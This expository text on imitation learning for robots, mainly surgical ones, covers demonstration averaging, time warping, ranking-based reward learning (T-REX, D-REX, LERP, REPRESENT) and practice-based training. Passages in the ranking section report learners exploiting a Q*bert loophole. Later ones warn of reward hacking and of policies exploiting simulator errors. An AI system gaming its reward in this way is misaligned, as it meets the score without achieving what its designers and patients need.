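The proofs also assume a finite list of possible actions, and some surgical choices are close to this. If seven demonstrators in ten pass a vessel at a safe distance on the left and three pass carelessly close on the right, a low-temperature copy will always go left, which is safer than a faithful copy that goes right three times in ten.

Most movements vary continuously, unlike choices from a list. If 100 surgeons place a stitch and a sensor records each position to a thousandth of a millimetre, nearly every position will get only one vote. Someone has to decide how close two positions must be to count as the same, and that decision can change which position wins. Suppose 70% of stitches come from consultants, who average the correct 5 mm from the wound edge with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The other 30% come from trainees, who average 3 mm with a standard deviation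 of 0.1 mm. If positions within 0.1 mm count as agreeing, 3 mm gets 21% of the votes and 5 mm gets 6%. If positions within 1 mm count, 5 mm wins by 48% to 41%.

Lowering the temperature of a continuous distribution has the same weakness. It favours the highest peak, and a small, very consistent group can produce a higher peak than a large group that varies. The peak can also move if the designers describe the same movement by, say, its speed instead of its duration.

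Designers can divide each dimension of a movement into intervals and take a vote among the demonstrations, but voting on each dimension separately can produce a movement that nobody made. Suppose 40% of demonstrators go left and high, 30% go right and low, and 30% go through the centre and low. Left wins the vote on side and low wins the vote on height, but nobody went left and low. Choosing the side first, and then the height only from demonstrators who went to that side, avoids this, but the result then depends on which dimension is chosen first.

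Limited data is another obstacle. ChessFormer learned from up to a billion games, while the suturing assistant learned to catch a surgeon's thread from 160 demonstrations. The proof for one expert with random errors assumes unlimited data in every situation.

Continuous movements have one advantage over chess moves because they can be averaged. Averaging several placements of a stitch cancels random errors, so a plain average can replace the vote. Averaging whole paths is harder, because two people making the same movement are rarely at the same point in it at the same time.

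## Recovering the intended movement from flawed demonstrations: helicopters and knot tying

Averaging can recover a whole movement if the computer first matches corresponding moments across the recordings. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, did this for stunt flying with a remote-controlled helicopter. Their expert pilot could fly flips, rolls and loops, but his loops varied and the helicopter drifted when it should have flipped on the spot. The team reasoned that if his errors differed from flight to flight, they might be able to combine the recordings to infer the flight he intended, even though he never flew it.

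### A hidden path and its warped copies

The method treats the intended flight as a hidden path z, which gives the helicopter's state (such as its position, speed and orientation) and the control inputs at every moment. Each point on the path leads to the next:

z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + noise,

where f is a rough physical model of the helicopter. This keeps the estimate close to something a helicopter can actually fly, which a plain average of several flights may not be. Each recorded moment is a noisy copy of some point on the path:

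yₖ(j) = z(τₖ(j)) + noise.

Here yₖ(j) is moment j of demonstration k, and τₖ(j) is the matching point on the hidden path. The path has twice as many points as the average demonstration, and each moment in a demonstration moves one, two or three points further along the path. A demonstration can therefore run at 0.5 to 1.5 times the average pace and can change pace, but it can't go backwards.

At the start, nobody knows the path, the alignment or the size of the errors. The algorithm estimates them in turn:

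1. With the alignment fixed, a Kalman smoother estimates the path. It combines the recordings with the physical model's predictions and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.
2. The algorithm uses this estimate to update the noise levels. Steps 1 and 2 make up one round of expectation-maximisation, the procedure often used to fit Dawid and Skene's model of clinicians who disagree.
3. Dynamic time warping matches each recording to the most likely path again. It finds the pairing of moments that fits best without changing their order.
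4. The algorithm repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

Step 3 treats the current best estimate of the path as if it were certain. This shortcut comes with no guarantee, but the team found it worked very well.

### Three misaligned curves

Suppose a surgeon means to lift an instrument over a ridge 8 mm high, raising it to 5 mm, then 10 mm, then lowering it back through 5 mm. The table shows the instrument's height in millimetres at seven moments in three attempts.

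| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second attempt | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0 | 1.3 | 6 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2 | 0 |

All three attempts clear the ridge, but their average peaks at 6.3 mm and hits it. Time warping pairs the heights 4, 12 and 5 in the first attempt with 6, 9 and 4 in the second, which cuts the total squared difference between the two attempts from 84 to 14. Once the third attempt is also aligned, the averages are 5, 10 and 5, which are the heights the surgeon intended but didn't achieve in any single attempt.

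The Kalman smoother then takes the physical model into account. The three peaks of 12, 9 and 9 have a variance of 3, so their average has a variance of 1. If the physical model predicts a peak of 9 mm with a variance of 4, the smoother weights each figure by one over its variance:

(10/1 + 9/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 9.8 mm.

The recovery works because the errors at the peak, +2, −1 and −1 mm, cancel. If the surgeon had overshot by 2 mm every time, the recovered path would overshoot too.

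Coates and colleagues added two terms for errors that might not cancel. One allows each recording to drift slowly away from the hidden path. The other treats the pilot's advice, such as keeping a flip in one place, as an extra measurement. Part of the "intended" flight therefore came from what the pilot said rather than what he flew. The loops are better evidence for the method, because the algorithm received no advice that they should be round, yet the recovered loops were rounder and more consistent than the demonstrated ones.

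The method also relied on people to judge the demonstrations. A fuller account, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), describes recording about ten demonstrations of a manoeuvre and keeping the five or so good ones. The model assumes the same noise level for every recording, so it would have given bad flights as much weight as good ones.

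### How well the helicopter flew

The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. On its first attempt, it flew a "tic-toc", swinging like an upside-down pendulum with its tail pointing at the ground. The team had repeatedly failed to make it do this with a path designed by hand. The evidence that it outperformed the pilot is his own judgement and plots comparing his flights with representative automatic ones.

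During a sequence of stunts, the helicopter's typical distance from its target path fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m after the team used data from its own flights to improve the physical model. This figure measures how closely the helicopter followed the recovered path, not whether that path was better than the pilot's. In rolls on the spot, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 m, compared with 4.6 m for the team's earlier controller, which followed a hand-designed path.

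Better control may explain much of the success. Alignment helped with control too, because it showed where in a manoeuvre the physical model was wrong, so the team could correct the model for each part of the flight. For emergency landings with the engine off, Abbeel and colleagues used only the pilot's best demonstration instead of combining several. They slowed it down so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed, and it landed safely in all 25 attempts. That record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, but it shows that one good demonstration and a good controller can be enough.

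### Tying a knot faster than the demonstrator

Van den Berg and colleagues (2010) applied the idea to surgical robots in *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning*. People guided a robot's arms by hand through a figure of eight and a two-handed knot. The team extracted a smooth reference path from recordings of these movements and had the robot follow it at gradually increasing speeds.

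To stay on the path as it sped up, the robot used a form of iterative learning control, which corrects each attempt using the errors of the previous one. In its simplest form, the rule is

uₙ₊₁(t) = uₙ(t) + L · eₙ(t),

where uₙ(t) is the command at moment t of attempt n, eₙ(t) is how far the robot fell short of the path, and L sets the size of the correction. Suppose the path calls for a movement of 10 mm, but friction and stretching cables mean that the arm covers only 80% of any distance commanded. With L = 1, the first command of 10 mm moves the arm 8 mm. The next command, 12 mm, moves it 9.6 mm, and the third, 12.4 mm, moves it 9.92 mm.

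If the arm covers only 60% of the distance at a higher speed, the next attempt will fall about 2.5 mm short, and the two after that 1.0 and 0.4 mm short. Raising the speed in small steps keeps these errors small. But the rule can only correct errors that recur, so it would not help with a thread that slips differently each time.

The robot's movements were smoother than the human-guided ones and 7 to 10 times faster than the best of them. But people guided the robot by pushing its arms, which is a slow way to tie a knot, so the result does not show that the robot was 7 times faster than a surgeon tying a knot by hand or operating the robot from a console.

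Later systems relied less on a fixed path. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a knot-tying robot that learned how the path should vary with the situation and could update it in real time. In *Learning Deformable Object Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control* (2026), Suresh and Atkeson had a robot tie a knot in mid-air by flicking a rope, in a movement lasting about half a second. The robot started from one imperfect human demonstration and typically needed fewer than ten practice attempts with the real rope. It corrected its movement using errors in the task, not just the arm's distance from a path. The method worked on seven kinds of rope, including latex surgical tubing.

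### A robot against a surgeon on a training exercise

In peg transfer, a standard exercise for learning keyhole surgery, the trainee moves six small blocks from one set of pegs to another and back, passing each block from one instrument to the other on the way. A Berkeley team began automating it in *Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (2020). The team's early systems matched human success rates but were 1.5 to 2 times slower than a skilled operator.

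*Superhuman Surgical Peg Transfer Using Depth-Sensing and Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hwang, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020) first reported that the robot succeeded in 94.1% of transfers with a handover, taking 8.1 seconds each, while a surgical resident succeeded in 93.2%, taking 8.6 seconds each. The success rates differ by about one block in 120, which is weak support for the word "superhuman".

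A later version of the paper reports clearer results for three forms of the exercise. The resident and the robot each attempted ten rounds of 12 transfers in each form. Nine volunteers who had never operated such a robot did six rounds each after five minutes of instruction. The table gives the average time per transfer and the number of successes.

| Form of the exercise | Volunteers | Surgical resident | Robot |
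|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | 12.3 s, 610 of 636 | 4.7 s, 120 of 120 | 5.2 s, 120 of 120 |
| Two arms working separately | 10.9 s, 626 of 642 | 4.8 s, 115 of 118 | 3.0 s, 120 of 120 |
| Handover between arms | 15.5 s, 599 of 632 | 7.9 s, 120 of 120 | 6.0 s, 120 of 120 |

The robot was faster whenever the task used two arms, but the resident was faster with one. The success rates do not show that either was more reliable. Even in the two-arm form, where the resident had all three failures, that split would occur about 12% of the time if both were equally reliable. The robot was clearly more precise, as it never hit a peg or its other arm, while the resident had a median of six collisions per round.

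The resident, a co-author of the paper, had performed over 900 procedures and was much better than the volunteers. But a claim to outperform surgeons in general would require testing more than one surgeon. The choice of human matters a great deal in such comparisons. *Deep-Learning-Based Control of a Decoupled Two-Segment Continuum Robot for Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2026) reports that a newer robot beat the Berkeley volunteers on the one-arm exercise, at 11.8 seconds per transfer against 12.3, but the resident was two and a half times faster than that robot.

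Hwang and colleagues' Berkeley robot located the blocks with a depth camera and calculated its own movements. A neural network, trained on random arm motions, compensated for the stretch in the robot's cables. Without that correction, only 14 of 79 handover transfers succeeded. The robot was not an imitation learner, although *Medical AI Gets a Grip*, a news summary, describes it as one. The summary appears to have confused it with an earlier Berkeley system that learned corrections from demonstrations.

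Much of the robot's speed came from working differently from the resident. It could pick up the next block with one arm while placing the previous one with the other. It also kept each block upright during the handover, whereas the resident turned it with a large wrist rotation. An average of the resident's movements, however well aligned, would still have included that rotation.

### Speeding up learned policies

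Robots trained by imitation usually move at their demonstrators' pace, and since 2025 researchers have tried to make them faster. *SAIL* (2025) adjusts speed to the complexity of the motion and reached up to 3.2 times the demonstrated speed on real robots. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the demonstrations before training, but less so where the demonstrated actions vary little, since low variation often means that the task needs precision. The resulting policies ran up to three times faster, and some also succeeded more often. The team attributes the higher success to the shorter sequence of decisions, which fits the theory that errors build up over a long task. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to speed up an already trained policy.

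Training on only the fastest recordings increases speed much less. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) tried this with DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. The selected recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the whole set, but the resulting policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the whole set. The paper's method learns how quickly people make similar movements when they are not steering a robot remotely, and applies that pace to the slower recordings.

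Speed can also reduce reliability. On a task of stacking three cups, the same paper cites SAIL as taking 14.7 seconds with a 40% success rate. The paper's own policy was 4.2 times faster and succeeded more than twice as often, though it learned from different demonstrations. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) points out that most such methods have no outside reference for how fast a task should be done, and takes one from videos of people. The human pace is not necessarily the best one for the task.

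### Does faster mean better?

Speed is a reasonable measure of performance in peg transfer, because the exercise is scored mainly on time and there is no tissue to injure. According to a study that the Berkeley team cites, trainees who do well at it also tend to do better in real keyhole surgery. The same link can't be assumed for a robot. A trainee who is quick with the pegs probably has good hand control and depth perception, which are useful in an operation. The robot was quick because it had an accurate camera, corrected cables and two arms that could work at once, but these don't help it recognise anatomy such as a bile duct.

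Speed is also riskier in living tissue. Following the same path ten times as fast takes a hundred times the acceleration, and tissue that tolerates a slow pull may tear under a sudden one. People supervising the robot would also have less time to step in. An instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 5 mm in the quarter of a second a surgeon might take to react, and 50 mm at ten times that speed.

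Practicing on tissue is also harder than practicing on rope. A robot can drop a rope and try again, but each stitch leaves a hole in the tissue, so the next attempt starts under different conditions. Iterative learning control could still correct the robot's repeatable errors through practice on a model before surgery, but not errors caused by how a particular patient's tissue deforms.

The measures of surgical skill covered earlier already cast doubt on speed as a guide to patients' outcomes. Ken Goldberg worked on both the knot-tying and peg-transfer robots. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, quotes him asking of a later suturing robot, "does this lead to better sutures, faster healing and less scarring?" The knot-tying and peg-transfer experiments did not measure any of these.

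### When demonstrators use different techniques

The helicopter method dealt with an easy form of disagreement. One pilot repeated manoeuvres whose ideal shape he knew, so most differences between his flights were slips or changes of pace. The equations include only one hidden path and treat every other difference between demonstrations as error.

If half the demonstrators pass to the left of a vessel and half to the right, the recovered path runs through it, as it did with squared error in behavioural cloning. The drift term doesn't prevent this, because both groups can be modelled as drifting from a shared path down the middle.

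Averaging demonstrations of knot tying can destroy the movement that makes the knot. According to the 2018 survey, the shape of the whole loop matters in a knot, but its exact start and end do not. If half of the surgeons loop the thread clockwise and half anticlockwise, the average of the two circles is a straight line back and forth, which does not tie a knot. If three out of five go clockwise, the average is a loop flattened to a fifth of its proper height. Choosing the direction that most surgeons used would at least give a loop that one of them had made.

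Time warping can hide such differences. *Spacetime Splines for Adaptive Robot Motions* (2026) cites a finding that too much alignment can make real differences in path look like differences in timing. A pause can also be part of the technique. If one surgeon stops to check for bleeding and another doesn't, the alignment treats the check as slow progress along the same path.

Newer methods still tend to assume a shared technique. *ESPADA* (2025), which uses time warping to mark the parts of a task that need precision, assumes that demonstrations usually differ in speed rather than in overall structure. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) likewise aligns recordings that follow similar paths. DemoSpeedup's rule could fail more dangerously because it speeds the robot up where demonstrators' actions vary, on the assumption that precision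 matters less there. Beside the vessel, some demonstrators go left and others go right, so the rule could speed the robot up where it should be most careful.

One remedy is to sort the recordings by technique and recover a separate path for each. This works if the techniques are easy to tell apart, as with clockwise and anticlockwise loops. Somebody must still choose between the paths, though, and each path is based on fewer recordings. Splitting ten recordings evenly between two techniques makes the random error in each path about 1.4 times what it would be if all ten showed the same technique.

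## Going past the demonstrator with rankings and practice

Aligning and averaging recordings can recover a movement that lies among them, but not one better than all of them. If all of a trainee's attempts at a row of stitches are poor in the same way, the average is poor too. A learner that knows which attempts were better can work out what changed as the attempts improved and continue in that direction. Copying only the best attempts doesn't achieve this. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, a policy trained on only the fastest 22% of recordings was barely faster than one trained on all of them, and it succeeded no more often.

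### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from ranked demonstrations. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so optimising that function tends to reproduce the demonstrators' own level of performance. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any demonstration optimal because nothing can score higher, but it can't explain the ranking because every demonstration scores the same.

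T-REX trains a neural network to give each situation s a reward r(s). The total for a demonstration is R = Σ r(s), summed over all its situations. If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the network's probability for that order is

P(j above i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)),

and the loss is −ln P. If the better demonstration has a total of 5 and the worse one 3, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are the other way round, the loss is 2.13.

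A few demonstrations can be enough because T-REX compares short clips. In most of the video games that Brown and colleagues used, 12 demonstrations gave only 66 pairs, but the team drew 6,000 pairs of clips from those demonstrations. Each clip is given the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some labels are therefore wrong, because a poor attempt can include good moments. The network's input is the screen with the score hidden, and training doesn't require a record of which buttons the player pressed.

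The learner then practises by reinforcement learning on the learned reward. This stage needs no human supervision, but the reward function is fixed, so practice cannot correct any mistakes in it.

### Three demonstrations and two possible rewards

Suppose a surgeon ranks three attempts at a row of ten stitches. The better attempts have more well-placed stitches. The table also gives the thread tension in newtons (N) for two versions of the example.

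| Attempt | Well-placed stitches | Tension if it varies | Tension if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 2 N | 1 N |
| Middle | 4 | 3 N | 2 N |
| Best | 6 | 2 N | 3 N |

One possible reward gives a point for each well-placed stitch, and another gives two points for each newton of tension. When tension varies, the stitch reward gives the three attempts totals of 2, 4 and 6, which puts all three pairs in the right order with a combined loss of 0.27. The tension reward gives totals of 4, 6 and 4, with a loss of 2.95. The learner therefore chooses the stitch reward, and with practice it may place all ten stitches well, although the best attempt had six well-placed stitches.

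When tension rises with rank, both rewards give totals of 2, 4 and 6, so both have a loss of 0.27 and the ranking can't separate them. A robot that learned the tension reward would pull the thread tighter than the surgeon ever did, until it tore the tissue. Mixing the two rewards equally would not prevent this, because once all ten stitches are in place, only more tension can raise the score.

More attempts of the same kind would not help either. An attempt with one well-placed stitch and a tension of 4 N would help if the surgeon ranked it last, because it would score highest under the tension reward. The most useful demonstrations for correcting a learned reward may therefore be failures that share an obvious feature with the successes.

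### Making a ranking out of noise

T-REX needs somebody to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed that requirement with a method called D-REX:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run it with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 25%, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
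3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, then practise on that reward.

D-REX assumes that the cloned policy is better than random and gets worse as the noise increases. Both assumptions held approximately in the nine simulated tasks the team tried. Pan and colleagues object that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. They also point out that a reward learned in advance can be unreliable when practice takes the learner into situations not covered by the demonstrations.

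Adding noise can help a learner recognise random slips as bad, but not a consistent bad habit. Suppose the demonstrators always insert the needle at 60 degrees when 90 is correct. The cloned policy does the same, and added noise varies the angle, sometimes to 90 degrees. The top-ranked runs then all use 60 degrees, so D-REX is likely to learn that 60 degrees is good. A person ranking real attempts could correct this if some of them used the right angle.

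### Scores against the best demonstration

The table shows the video-game results for both methods. They learned from different demonstrations, so each score belongs beside its own best demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
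| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q∗bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and on two simulated robots. On one of the robots, Hopper, D-REX scored 2,072 and the best demonstration scored 1,168, but a standard imitation method scored 2,700.

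The demonstrators in these comparisons were easy to beat, because they were programs that the researchers had stopped training partway through. The teams also ran each method three times and reported the run with the best true score, which would be impossible in a task without a known score. When Brown and colleagues gave T-REX correctly ranked demonstrations by human novices, it outscored the best demonstration in three of five games.

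The failures are more informative for surgery. On Hero, T-REX scored 0, while a simple copying method scored 2,167. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. A learner that extrapolates can therefore perform far worse than its demonstrators, which is less likely if it copies them faithfully.

The largest gains are the least convincing. In Q∗bert, T-REX's learner found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. Its learned reward was a poor predictor of true scores in higher-scoring games, so the learner may have found the trick partly by luck. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both tricks raise the game's score, but someone who wanted a skilful player might not count them as success.

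### How good the ranking has to be

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on rankings that contained errors. On Hopper, it still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. For the video games, they paid online workers to compare recordings. The workers' majority choices were right for 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these choices, T-REX still beat its demonstrator in five of the eight games.

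Surgeons' ratings could supply rankings of this kind, but with the Illinois colectomy ratings, the higher-rated surgeon would have fewer complications only about two times in three. That accuracy is near the bottom of the online workers' range. Besides the number of errors, it matters whether raters make the same ones. If they all mistook speed for quality, the learned reward function would reward speed.

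T-REX could also learn from demonstrations ranked by when an improving program produced them, with results mostly comparable to those from a correct ranking. But if recordings of a surgical trainee over several years were ranked this way, the learned reward might favour inflamed tissue and long operations, because trainees usually get harder cases as they improve.

### Giving more weight to the size of the difference

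D-REX asks only that the less noisy run score higher, whether the noise levels are 5% and 10% or 5% and 95%. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, use this extra information in a method called LERP. If the noisier run has noise level ηᵢ and the cleaner one ηⱼ, their loss is

ln[1 + exp(−(Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / √(ln ηᵢ − ln ηⱼ))].

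For equal confidence in both pairs in the example, the reward function must separate 5% noise from 95% by about twice as much as it separates 5% from 10%. Pairs with similar noise levels also get more weight, which should help the learner detect small differences in quality.

LERP had the highest average score of the methods compared on 10 of 12 simulated tasks, and it beat the best demonstration on nine. It ordered 82.0% of the most similar pairs correctly, compared with 76.3% for D-REX. But it scored only 613 on Ant, a four-legged robot, while plain behavioral cloning scored 697.

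A policy can score well even when the learned reward it was trained on is wrong. Huo and colleagues checked their learned rewards on runs by a program more skilled than the demonstrator. On Hopper, LERP's reward had a −0.62 correlation with the true reward, so it tended to give the better of these runs lower scores. Yet the policy trained on that reward had the best Hopper score of any method. Practice may have stopped at a good policy before the learner reached behavior for which the reward was misleading, in which case more practice could have made the policy worse.

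### When extrapolation is guaranteed

Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for D-REX's kind of learner to beat its demonstrator. It applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of well-placed stitches. The learner must do better if

G > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

G is the gap between the demonstrator's score and the best possible one, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The term d measures how much the features the learner encounters differ from those it would encounter under the best possible behaviour.

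Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.05, the last term is 10. The guarantee can cover a demonstrator who scores 80, if d is below 10, but not one who scores 95. A learner may still beat the better demonstrator, but there is less room for improvement and less tolerance for errors in the reward. Calculating d requires knowing the best behaviour, so the condition explains when extrapolation should be easy, but we can't use it to certify a particular robot.

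The same paper shows why comparisons are informative. If each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining reward functions, seven comparisons rule out more than 99% of the original set. Real comparisons are seldom this independent. In the stitching example with rising tension, all three pairs rule out the same reward functions, so the second and third add no information.

### Separating the task from each person's style

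Rankings can mislead a learner when demonstrators use different techniques, because a feature of one person's style may look like a mark of quality. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, address this with REPRESENT, which splits the reward for demonstrator i into two parts:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ.

R₀ is the task reward, which all demonstrators share. Sᵢ is the reward for demonstrator i's style, and αᵢ is its weight.

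For each person's style, REPRESENT first learns a rough reward and policy from their demonstrations. It runs the policy with different amounts of noise and fits a smooth curve to how the estimated score falls as noise rises. It then trains the shared and personal rewards together to match these curves. A penalty keeps the personal rewards small so that anything useful to everyone goes into the shared reward, R₀, and another term makes each style distinguishable from the others.

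Suppose two surgeons both value a watertight join, but one prefers to approach it from the left and the other from the right. Their shared preference for a watertight join should go into R₀, and their preferences about side into the personal rewards. But if both surgeons also overvalue speed, that mistake will go into R₀ too, because REPRESENT treats what the demonstrators have in common as the task.

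Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on three simulated bodies, each with demonstrations in two styles. These are the average scores when each method learned from both styles together.

| Body | Demonstrations | Plain copy | D-REX | REPRESENT, shared reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,393 | 1,102 | 1 | 1,692 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,208 | 960 | 3,149 | 3,540 |
| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 723 | 83 | 9,351 |

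D-REX did well on HalfCheetah but failed on the other two, which supports the idea that mixed styles can interfere with a method based on noise. However, REPRESENT did not fully separate style from the task. On Hopper, adding one demonstrator's style reward raised its score from 1,692 to 2,893, so that "style" must have included something useful for the task. The team also reported each policy's highest true score, which again makes the results look better than they should.

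The test with human demonstrations showed smaller gains. People steered a simulated robot arm to move a kettle in one of two styles, either pushing its body or holding the handle. The score was the kettle's distance from its goal, added up over time, so lower scores were better. Policies that kept to one style improved on that style's demonstrations by about 1% and 3%. The policy trained on the shared reward alone scored 106, compared with 123 for the better style's demonstrations.

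REPRESENT also needs each demonstration to be labeled with its style. Surgeons' names could serve as these labels, but only if each surgeon uses a single technique.

### Practice on real robots

A robot can also improve on its demonstrations if someone tells it which of its own attempts succeeded. The robotics company Physical Intelligence says demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the company's remedy, a training method called Recap. It starts with a model that has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

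Engineers first train the model further on demonstrations of the chosen task. The robot then attempts the task, people label each attempt a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. From these attempts, a second network learns a value function that predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts.

Recap uses the value function to grade individual actions. Suppose the function predicts that a shirt needs another 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30 more. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those actions have an "advantage" of +20. If the later prediction is 80, the advantage is −30. Recap labels each action as positive or negative according to whether its advantage passes a threshold, and trains the model on all of them with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the model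 always receives the positive label, so bad attempts can stay in the training data without the robot copying them.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In the main tests, success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. Assembling boxes took more data. Output fell after the first round of 960 practice attempts and doubled only after a second round of the same size.

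In the clearest test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. The team started each shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that practice can remove a specific fault if someone can recognise it in the result.

These experiments compare the robot with earlier versions of itself, so they show that it did better with practice than by copying alone, but not that it outperformed its demonstrators. The team also acknowledges that even expert operators don't intervene consistently well. Recap nevertheless labels every human correction as positive, including any that repeat a shared bad habit.

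*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses more detailed labels. People grade each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes. The model also receives each recording's length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. When running the model, engineers can ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, this single model matched the separate π∗0.6 models on laundry, espresso and boxes.

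However, π0.7 learned partly from recordings of robots that had already improved through practice, so its results don't show that quality labels alone can replace practice. Ai and colleagues compared it with people on one task, folding a shirt with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It matched expert operators, but these were their first attempts with that robot, and they would probably improve with practice.

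### Proofs, shirts and patients

Practice works best when somebody can check the result quickly, and mathematics is the extreme case. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes an AI system from OpenAI refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. According to Fortnow, the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

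The machine-checked proof establishes that the result is correct, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the system, so crediting the result to practice against a proof checker would be a guess. Mathematics with a proof checker differs from surgery in the feedback available. A checker returns the same output for a given proof every time, and a failed proof wastes only computing time. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

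Checking a shirt-folding policy takes longer but is still manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 70% to 90%, a team would need about 60 attempts with each version of the policy. At no more than 200 seconds per attempt, one robot could finish all 120 or so in under seven hours.

Surgical outcomes are much harder to learn from. Suppose a careless stitch raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 4%. Nothing leaks in 96 of every 100 operations with that stitch, so a robot that learned from success labels would count the stitch as good. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would need about 1,140 operations with each kind of stitch, and the careless one would cause about 23 extra leaks. The team would also have to wait days or weeks for each result, then work out which of thousands of movements caused it.

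Surgical robots therefore practise mostly in simulation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of reinforcement learning, imitation learning and related methods. It found no report of a robot carrying out a policy learned by reinforcement learning on its own in a living patient. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed around regulators' requirements.

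Only seven of the studies compared the same system in simulation and on a real robot. The real robot did slightly better in some, but its success rate was up to 50 percentage points lower in others. Shahid and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, in which a robot finds a shortcut that earns the reward without achieving the clinical purpose.

Learned simulators, which predict what a camera would see after each movement, could make practice cheaper, but they add another source of error. If simulated tissue never tears, for instance, practice in the simulator won't teach a robot to pull gently. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a simulator's mistakes to get a high estimated score, and concludes that simulated results can't replace physical measurements.

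## A robot trained to clip and cut in gallbladder surgery

A surgical robot has few safe ways to practise, so its designers can put their effort into the demonstrations instead. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used this approach to train a robot to do a central part of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The robot completed this part on all eight ex vivo pig gallbladders in the test, none of which had appeared in its training data.

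This part of the operation has 17 steps. The robot first grips the neck of the gallbladder. It then places two clips near the bottom of the left-hand tube and one near the top, and cuts the tube. After each clip and after the cut, the instrument returns to a fixed home position so that a person can load the next clip or change the tool. The robot then repeats these eight steps on the right-hand tube.

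### Instructions in words

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) consists of a planner and a movement model. Every three seconds, the planner takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the surgical area. It then outputs the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also outputs a flag that shows whether a correction is needed.

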